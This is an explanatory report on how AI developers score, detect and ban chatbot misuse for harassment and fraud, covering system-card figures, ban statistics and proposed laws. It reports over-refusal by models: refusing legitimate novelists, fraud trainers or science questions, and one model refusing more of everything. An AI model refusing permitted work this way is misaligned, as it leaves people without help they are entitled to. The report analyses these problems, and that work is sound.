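### OpenAI's scores for harassment and fraud

Developers publish results from their own tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that 82.2% of the model's answers in the harassment test contained nothing that OpenAI's policy forbids, the lowest score in any of the nine categories. The score for non-violent illicit behaviour, which presumably includes fraud and other crimes, was 99.3%.

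These scores count refusals, warnings and harmless help alike as safe answers, so they are not refusal rates. OpenAI built the test from conversations that resemble difficult cases in real use, concentrating on cases its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. GPT-5.5's score of 82.2% for harassment therefore doesn't mean that 18% of people who ask it for help with harassment get it. Its score for fraud was 99.3%, but the harassment examples may be harder, so the gap doesn't show that the model is worse at refusing harassment than fraud.

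The choice of examples made a large difference to the scores of ChatGPT agent, an earlier product. OpenAI reports that it scored 100% on an easier, standard test in a category that combined threatening harassment with hate and extremist propaganda, and 80.3% for threatening harassment on the harder examples.

In July, OpenAI stopped scoring harassment separately. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company merged harassment with hate because the two categories overlapped. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, scored 98.2% in the merged category.

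| Model | Harassment (April) | Hate (April) | Merged category (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70.6% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | 86.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 98.2% |

For the three oldest models, the merged score is identical to the old hate score. If OpenAI had pooled the two sets of examples, each merged score would fall between the old hate and harassment scores. OpenAI may have copied the old hate scores without rerunning the models, or the harassment examples may no longer be in the test. Either way, the difference between 82.2% and 98.2% is not evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is better than GPT-5.5 at refusing to harass people.

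The merged test may also be small. In July and August, the newer models all scored 100%, 98.2% or 96.5% on it, which matches zero, one or two failures in 57 examples. If the test has 57 examples, a model that failed once could have a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 9%.

The figures on fraud are no more specific. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% for non-violent illicit behaviour in July. In August OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday model with new versions of Sol and the smaller Luna, which scored 99.7% and 99.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Neither set of results lists scams separately. A model could do badly on romance scams and still score 99% if they were a small part of the test. OpenAI runs these tests without its other safeguards, such as content filters.

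OpenAI has also started testing how its models treat users under 18, the age group where cyberbullying matters most. The tests cover six categories, none of which is bullying: age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance, self-harm, and gore.

### Violations in ordinary use

OpenAI separately estimates how often a model produces harassment in everyday conversations, because hard examples cannot show this. It takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write a new final answer, and labels the results with an automated grader.

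OpenAI estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 answers might break its harassment policy. Three months later, it put the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol at 8.6, but it had changed its method in between and warns that the old and new estimates are not comparable. When it applied the new method to both models, it found no statistically significant change in harassment, only in sexual content and mental health.

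Most people who use ChatGPT are not trying to harass anyone, so violations could be a small share of all answers even if the model complied with most requests for abuse. If 10 in every 100,000 requests were for an abusive message and the model wrote 8.6 of those messages, it would be complying with 86% of such requests. The estimate is more useful for judging scale. At 8.6 per 100,000, a billion answers would include about 86,000 violations before any filter blocked them.

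### Why the companies' scores cannot be ranked

Anthropic tests its models against its own usage policy, and the summary of its September 2026 results describes the outcome in words. In multi-turn tests of harmful requests, Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 also refused malicious requests to operate a computer about as often as other recent Claude models. These statements cover many kinds of misuse together, so a weakness on bullying or scams could go unnoticed.

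Even if every company published a single percentage for how well its model handles harassment requests, the model with the highest score would not necessarily be the safest. A company that tests only requests its previous model handled wrongly will score lower than one that tests a random sample.

Companies' refusal scores are hard to compare, partly because their rules differ. Anthropic's policy forbids bullying by name and OpenAI's does not, so the same mocking poem about a colleague might fail one company's test and pass the other's. Some tests include the safety instructions a company adds to its own app, and others use the model alone. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores even between its own system cards, because its policies, graders and examples change. To rank models fairly, one outside group would need to send the same requests to every model and grade the answers by the same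 rules.

### When the refusal is the mistake

A model that refused every request involving a scam or an insult would score perfectly on all these tests, but it would also fail many people who have honest reasons to ask about fraud and bullying. Refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

Legitimate and harmful requests can be very similar, as a few invented examples show. A novelist asks for the messages that three girls send to a classmate in one chapter, and a pupil could ask for the same messages in order to send them. A bank's fraud trainer wants a convincing fake delivery notice to test staff, and a swindler wants one to steal card numbers. A boy mocked in a group chat pastes in everything his classmates wrote and asks for a firm reply that will make them stop, while a bully asks only for something funny about Tom's stammer. A filter that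 checks for abusive words would block the boy and let the bully through, because the boy's request contains far more abuse.

A model that refuses only a small share of honest users can still turn away more of them than scammers. Suppose 10,000 people ask for a sample scam message and 100 of them are scammers. A model that refuses 95% of the scammers and 2% of everyone else turns away 95 scammers and 198 honest users, so about two-thirds of its refusals are mistakes. If half of the 10,000 were scammers, the same model would turn away 4,750 scammers and only 100 honest users. The right level of caution therefore depends on the share of scammers among the people asking, which a developer can estimate only roughly.

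Developers report that over-refusal is now uncommon. Anthropic found "very low rates" of it in Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on topics that its usage policy covers, and reports much the same in its summary for Mythos 5.1. Such summaries don't make clear whether the legitimate requests tested included any as awkward as the novelist's or the trainer's, and a test made up mostly of easy requests would make over-refusal look rare.

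Models that refuse more harmful requests sometimes refuse more legitimate ones too. In tests on computer security, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones. Better training can reduce this conflict. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and is also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless, judgemental caveats. OpenAI also notes that GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may owe some of its higher scores against attempts to get round its safeguards to a tendency to refuse more of everything, including legitimate requests.

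Outside measurements of Claude Fable 5 cover biology and computer security, not harassment. When its filters detect a risky request in these areas, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing no such switch in more than 95% of sessions. But according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch on about 8% of its benchmark tasks, mostly science questions, and another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

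None of these figures measures over-refusal on bullying or fraud, but they show that a model can have a low average refusal rate and still refuse almost all requests on one subject. A novelist writing about bullies, or a charity that advises scam victims, could in principle be refused every day while the average user rarely is.

### People who paste in a suspicious message

Excessive caution would especially harm people who use chatbots to check whether something is a scam. They often paste in the whole message, so their requests contain the text that a crude fraud filter would flag. For example, an investigator at OpenAI gave ChatGPT a screenshot of a text message from someone posing as a TikTok recruiter, and the model correctly identified it as a scam.

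OpenAI said in October 2025 that people were using ChatGPT millions of times a month to identify and avoid scams, and estimated that this was up to three times as often as others used it for scams. It also said it had seen ChatGPT help people recognise each scam operation it described that month and advise them on how to stay safe.

The ratio omits most of the information needed to weigh benefit against harm. OpenAI doesn't give its method or any counts, and "up to" means that three is the top of a range it doesn't state. The ratio compares numbers of uses, but the consequences of each use differ greatly. Someone may ask about a text message that would never have fooled them, while a scammer can send one translated pitch to thousands of phones. The ratio also doesn't measure how often ChatGPT wrongly called a real scam safe, or how many people ignored a correct warning.

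The two claims together also imply that people were using ChatGPT for scams at least half a million times a month, if "millions" means at least two million checks a month and checks outnumber scam uses by no more than four to one. Many of those uses may have been single translated sentences, but the figure is still large compared with the few dozen networks that OpenAI had publicly described by then.

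The estimate is still a good reason not to block the whole subject. A model can usually distinguish a request to assess a message from a request to write one, so it can help the recipient without helping the sender. The distinction is less clear when a user asks what a convincing scam would look like, since the answer could help someone recognize a scam or write one.

### Partial answers

A model can also give part of what a user asks for and leave out the harmful part. OpenAI calls this a safe completion, and now uses the "safe completion rate" as the main measure in its tests of harmful requests. According to Knowt's *GPT-5 System Card*, a set of study notes on OpenAI's document, OpenAI reasons that training a model only to comply or refuse makes it rigid, and that a model that aims for the most helpful answer within safe limits should do better on requests that could serve an honest or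 a dishonest purpose.

A model might give the fraud trainer, for example, a fake delivery notice from an invented company, with its warning signs marked and no working link. It might give the novelist a scene that describes the messages and their effect on the girl but quotes only one or two in full. It can give the mocked boy all the help he asked for, because a firm reply that threatens nobody is harmless. It might also suggest that he keep screenshots and tell an adult.

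Partial answers give less protection when the user can easily supply what is missing. A scammer can add a real company's name and a link to the trainer's example in a minute. They can also delete any labels, which is why Heiding and Lermen ignored disclaimers in their phishing test. Partial answers should protect better against technical requests, such as how to exploit a security weakness, because a general explanation is far from a usable method. On the UK AI Security Institute's actionability scale, the technical explanation might score 2 and the edited email 3, one step below ready to use.

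Answering with a weaker model, as Anthropic does for some requests to Fable 5, would do little to prevent fraud, because much older models already wrote usable scam emails. Partial answers may be least effective against bullying, because the bully already knows the victim's name and what will hurt, and can easily add them to a general insult.

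## Finding and banning abusers after the model has answered

Once a chatbot has written a scam message, the developer can only find the account and close it, which prevents further requests from that account but leaves the scammer with the message. Developers describe this process in outline and publish little about how well it works.

### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) has the fullest description of how abusers are found and banned, though it focuses on violence. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the same methods for all kinds of violations.

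Detection usually starts with software that scans what users type and how they behave. Classifiers label messages as permitted or prohibited, and reasoning models can assess longer exchanges. Hash-matching compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, so it can't catch a newly written scam letter. Other people can also report a user, as Jane Doe did.

Trained staff then read the flagged conversation, the messages around it and any relevant earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer investigation. OpenAI can respond to a violation with a warning, limits on the account or a ban, depending partly on how serious the violation is and on the user's record. On a help page, OpenAI tells users who get a warning to reread the rules, change what they are doing, and appeal if they think the company made a mistake. A warning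 lets users who misunderstood the rules correct their behaviour, but it also alerts scammers that they have been noticed.

When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop new ones. It doesn't explain how it links accounts, presumably because abusers would then know what to change. Email addresses may be one way, since in one case OpenAI found a ChatGPT account registered with an address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

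OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That threshold suits a planned attack better than a romance scam that will take someone's savings weeks later. OpenAI sometimes goes further, as when it gave the authorities information about the Poipet network, but it publishes no threshold for reporting fraud. Parents who link their account to a teenager's may get an alert if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI mentions no such alert for a teenager who is bullying someone.

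### Why an account's history helps

OpenAI banned a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to draw up schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its finances. Some users there asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. A hotel with live-in staff might need the same administrative help, and a law student might ask about the penalties. But the centre also generated material for its schemes, and a reviewer who sees all of these requests together has much less reason to believe an innocent explanation.

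Weak signs of fraud are more informative in combination. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a scammer, and a certain sign is ten times as common among scammers as among other users. An account with that sign has only about a 1% chance of being a scammer's. With three such signs, the chance rises to about 50% if the signs are independent, and by less if they overlap, as real signs do. Even in the independent case, about half the suspects would be innocent, which is a good reason to have a person check each account before banning it.

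A user's history should also help identify bullying, since forty requests in a month for jokes about the same girl are much more suspicious than one. But a pupil asking for help against a bully may also name the same classmate forty times, so a reviewer would have to read the requests, not just count them.

Investigators may need to compare accounts, because some patterns of abuse don't show up in any single one. OpenAI describes a group of Korean-language accounts used for malware and phishing. Each account seemed to stick to one narrow task, and many were active at the same limited times of day.

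### Sharing signals between companies

A chatbot developer sees a scammer's drafts, a messaging service sees who receives them, and a bank sees the payment, so each can find accounts that the others missed. A lead from WhatsApp started the Poipet investigation, and a tip from Meta led OpenAI (2025) to accounts used to translate between Urdu and English for a task scam. OpenAI also shared its findings with Meta after banning the romance-baiting network that approached men through golf posts, and Meta then carried out its own investigation.

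OpenAI says it shares "indicators" and "threat signals", but does not specify what they are or how sure it must be before sharing them. The shared information could include phone numbers, web addresses and account names. An innocent person could lose accounts at several companies because of a mistaken signal, and each company might treat the others' suspicion as confirmation.

### Where enforcement fails

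Bans often come late. "Date Bait" and the Chinese dating apps were already operating on a large scale when OpenAI and Anthropic exposed them. In the Poipet case, OpenAI gives neither the date of the first scam message nor the number of accounts it banned. Neither company appears to publish the typical time between an account's first violation and its ban, which would be very useful to know.

Companies also rely on outsiders to find abusers. Besides the tips from WhatsApp and Meta, an independent researcher pointed Anthropic to the Telegram bot for romance scammers, and OpenAI banned three accounts after Associated Press reporters shared their findings. These cases show that internal detection misses some organised abuse, but not how much, because a company has more reason to credit a partner's tip than to describe abuse its own software routinely catches.

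Human reviewers can mistakenly ban legitimate users or let abusers keep using the service. According to Doe's complaint, an employee restored the man's account a day after software had deactivated it.

OpenAI reports that scammers, especially large scam centres, often respond to a ban by trying to restart with some changes to their behaviour. "Stop News", an influence operation that probably came from Russia, also returned to ChatGPT after a ban. A new account is a small expense for a scam centre with hundreds of workers. A ban might deter someone who harasses a former partner on impulse, though James Florence used more than 60 accounts on other services to pursue his victims.

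Other banned users move to a different company's model. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation, and OpenAI linked it to the people behind "A2Z", a campaign OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published a detailed account. The ban may not have caused the move, since many networks use several models from the start.

No developer can ban the user of a downloaded model. The Senate Aging Committee gives the example of FraudGPT, a criminal service with no safeguards that writes phishing emails and scam pages for prices from $200 a month to $1,700 a year. The sellers know roughly who their customers are but don't want to stop them. Police have trouble tracing such a service because it takes payment in cryptocurrency, runs over the anonymous Tor network and can rent servers from companies that ignore court orders. If OpenAI or Anthropic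 enforced their rules better, FraudGPT could gain customers, although $200 a month is a real expense for a small-scale fraudster.

### What a count of bans can show

By October 2024 OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations that year, according to its *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024). A year later it reported disrupting over 40 networks since February 2024. Its February 2026 report describes seven more cases, but the company doesn't seem to have published a newer total. These totals don't show how many accounts were involved, because networks might vary widely in size.

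Anthropic (2026) counts accounts instead, and its latest total is nearly eight times the previous one. The earlier rows of the table come from Anthropic's February 2025 figures and its updates in August 2025 and January 2026.

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
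| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic does not explain the increase. Abuse may have grown, detection may have improved, or a few operators may have registered millions of accounts. The grounds for a ban may also have widened. In August 2025 Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy, but by January 2026 it also listed violations of its commercial terms and of its rules on which countries may use Claude. Some of the 11.4 million accounts may therefore have been banned only because their users logged in from a country where Claude isn't allowed.

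These totals don't show what share of abusers were caught, because nobody knows how many there were. A hypothetical 100,000 banned scammers would be about 91% of all scammers if there were 110,000, but only 5% if there were two million. Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown of its bans by offence. A breakdown should be feasible, because it already divides its child-safety reports by how it found the material.

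Outside tips could help OpenAI estimate roughly what share of scammers it catches. Suppose WhatsApp passes on details that match 100 scammers' ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI finds that it had already banned 30 of them. That would suggest its own detection catches about 30% of scammers of that kind. The estimate would be too high if the same careless scammers are easy for both companies to find, but it would still be much more informative than a total number of bans. OpenAI has received several tips it could use this way but has not published such a comparison.

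### Privacy and wrongful bans

To find abusers, software scans users' conversations and staff sometimes read them, including conversations about illnesses, debts and marriages. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. It does not say how many conversations they open or how many of those turn out to be harmless.

The reviewers also read messages from people who never agreed to share them, because scammers paste in their victims' replies. A scammer's account may contain a widow's letters about her late husband, for example. Those letters could also allow someone to warn her. OpenAI's description of the Poipet case doesn't mention warning any of the targets, perhaps because the chats rarely included a way to reach them.

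Such warnings can be valuable. In Operation Level Up, the FBI searches complaints for people who are still in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam and contacts them. By the end of 2025 it had notified more than 8,100 people, 77% of whom did not know they were being scammed, according to the Senate Aging Committee. The estimated savings exceeded $511 million, or about $63,000 a person. Reading a scammer's chats is easier to justify if it leads to warnings for victims and not just a closed account.

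The appeal figures give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans the wrong people. It overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 0.4% of the total, but only 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the others had been wrongly banned at the same rate as those who appealed, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes. That is almost certainly too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. But 42,000 is probably too low, because some innocent people surely gave up or opened another account.

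Anthropic cannot have given most of these cases much human attention. The total works out to about 63,000 bans a day, and spending five minutes reviewing each one would take more than 650 full-time staff every day of the week. Software presumably decides most cases. This may be reasonable for a batch of accounts that one program registered overnight, but it is less reasonable for a novelist whose chapters about a romance scammer resemble a real scam.

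### Proposed legal duties

In July 2026 the staff of the Senate Aging Committee recommended several anti-fraud bills, which the committee has not formally adopted. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, a campaigning group, proposed a longer list in written testimony to the committee. In *The AI Deception Machine*, Winters (2026) discloses that the group drafted the model legislation for one of the chatbot bills and is suing Meta over scam advertisements.

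| Bill | Whom it would mainly affect | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| National Strategy for Combating Scams Act | FBI | Require one national strategy, where at least 13 agencies now have a role |
| ReportScams.gov Act | Federal agencies | Create a single website for reporting scams |
| NO FAKES Act | Makers and hosts of AI replicas | Ban copies of a person's voice or likeness without consent |
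| SCAM Act | Advertising platforms | Make them answerable for scam advertisements |
| People-First Chatbot Act | Chatbot companies | Require disclosures and regular safety assessments |
| STOP Act | Banks | Allow short holds on suspicious payments |

Congress had passed none of these by late July. The STOP Act had cleared the House Financial Services Committee by 51 votes to none.

None of the bills the committee's staff recommended would require chatbot companies to monitor their users. There is a serious case for requiring it, because a company that investigates abuse pays for the staff and then publishes cases that embarrass it, while a competitor that doesn't investigate avoids the expense and the embarrassment. The EU's ban on AI nudification is a partial step toward such a requirement, since it counts abuse detection among the possible safeguards.

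However, a general duty to monitor would make scanning private conversations a legal requirement rather than a company's choice. If the law penalised companies for missing scammers but not for wrongful bans, they would ban users too readily. Organised criminals could switch to downloaded models, leaving mostly ordinary users under surveillance. Requiring companies to publish detection and error rates, checked by outside auditors, would put much of the same pressure on them while intruding far less on privacy.

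Liability for losses would give companies a direct financial reason to act. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed that online platforms should repay banks that compensate victims if the platforms knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Neither measure is aimed at the company whose chatbot drafted the message. Winters wants platforms held responsible for the scam advertisements they sell and urges Congress not to give AI developers new immunity.

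The same idea would be harder to apply to chatbots. A bank handles the stolen money, and a platform can take down an advertisement. A developer's chatbot may have translated three of the 400 messages in a scammer's courtship of a victim, and a court would have to decide how much of the loss those three caused. To avoid liability, developers might refuse to translate any affectionate messages. Limiting liability to accounts that a company had identified as fraudulent and then left open or carelessly restored would avoid most of these problems. It would also fit the central complaint in the Doe case, though Doe's losses were not mainly financial.

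American regulators have moved away from holding toolmakers responsible. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could generate unlimited fake reviews. Winters calls this a corporate pardon. The opposing argument is that the maker of a general writing tool should not be held responsible for what customers do with the text. X and xAI defended Grok in much the same way.

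Better reporting channels are the least controversial proposal. The ReportScams.gov Act would give each victim a tracking number and a list of the agencies that received the report. According to Winters, an FBI team can freeze about half the money at risk if a case reaches it quickly enough. But of more than 201,000 complaints from older people in 2025, only 642 reached the team, and it froze less than half a percent of the money lost. Winters would also require platforms to help victims report scams and to share relevant information with investigators.

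A reporting website doesn't help people who don't yet know they are victims, and few victims could name the chatbot that wrote to them. Payment holds avoid both problems, since a bank can stop a suspicious transfer whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages. Holds also delay some legitimate payments, and a customer in love with the scammer may insist that the transfer go ahead. Winters thinks customers should get a decision on a held payment by the end of the next business day.

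These proposals offer much less to victims of harassment. The NO FAKES Act could help someone whose harasser clones her voice or fakes a video of her, but it would not cover written abuse. A duty to answer victims' reports within a fixed time would address the problem Doe says she had when she made a report. It would need protection against false reports, because harassers file them too. The Chinese operators who targeted Hui Bo claimed to have done so. OpenAI already reserves the right to act against people who submit "manifestly unfounded notices".
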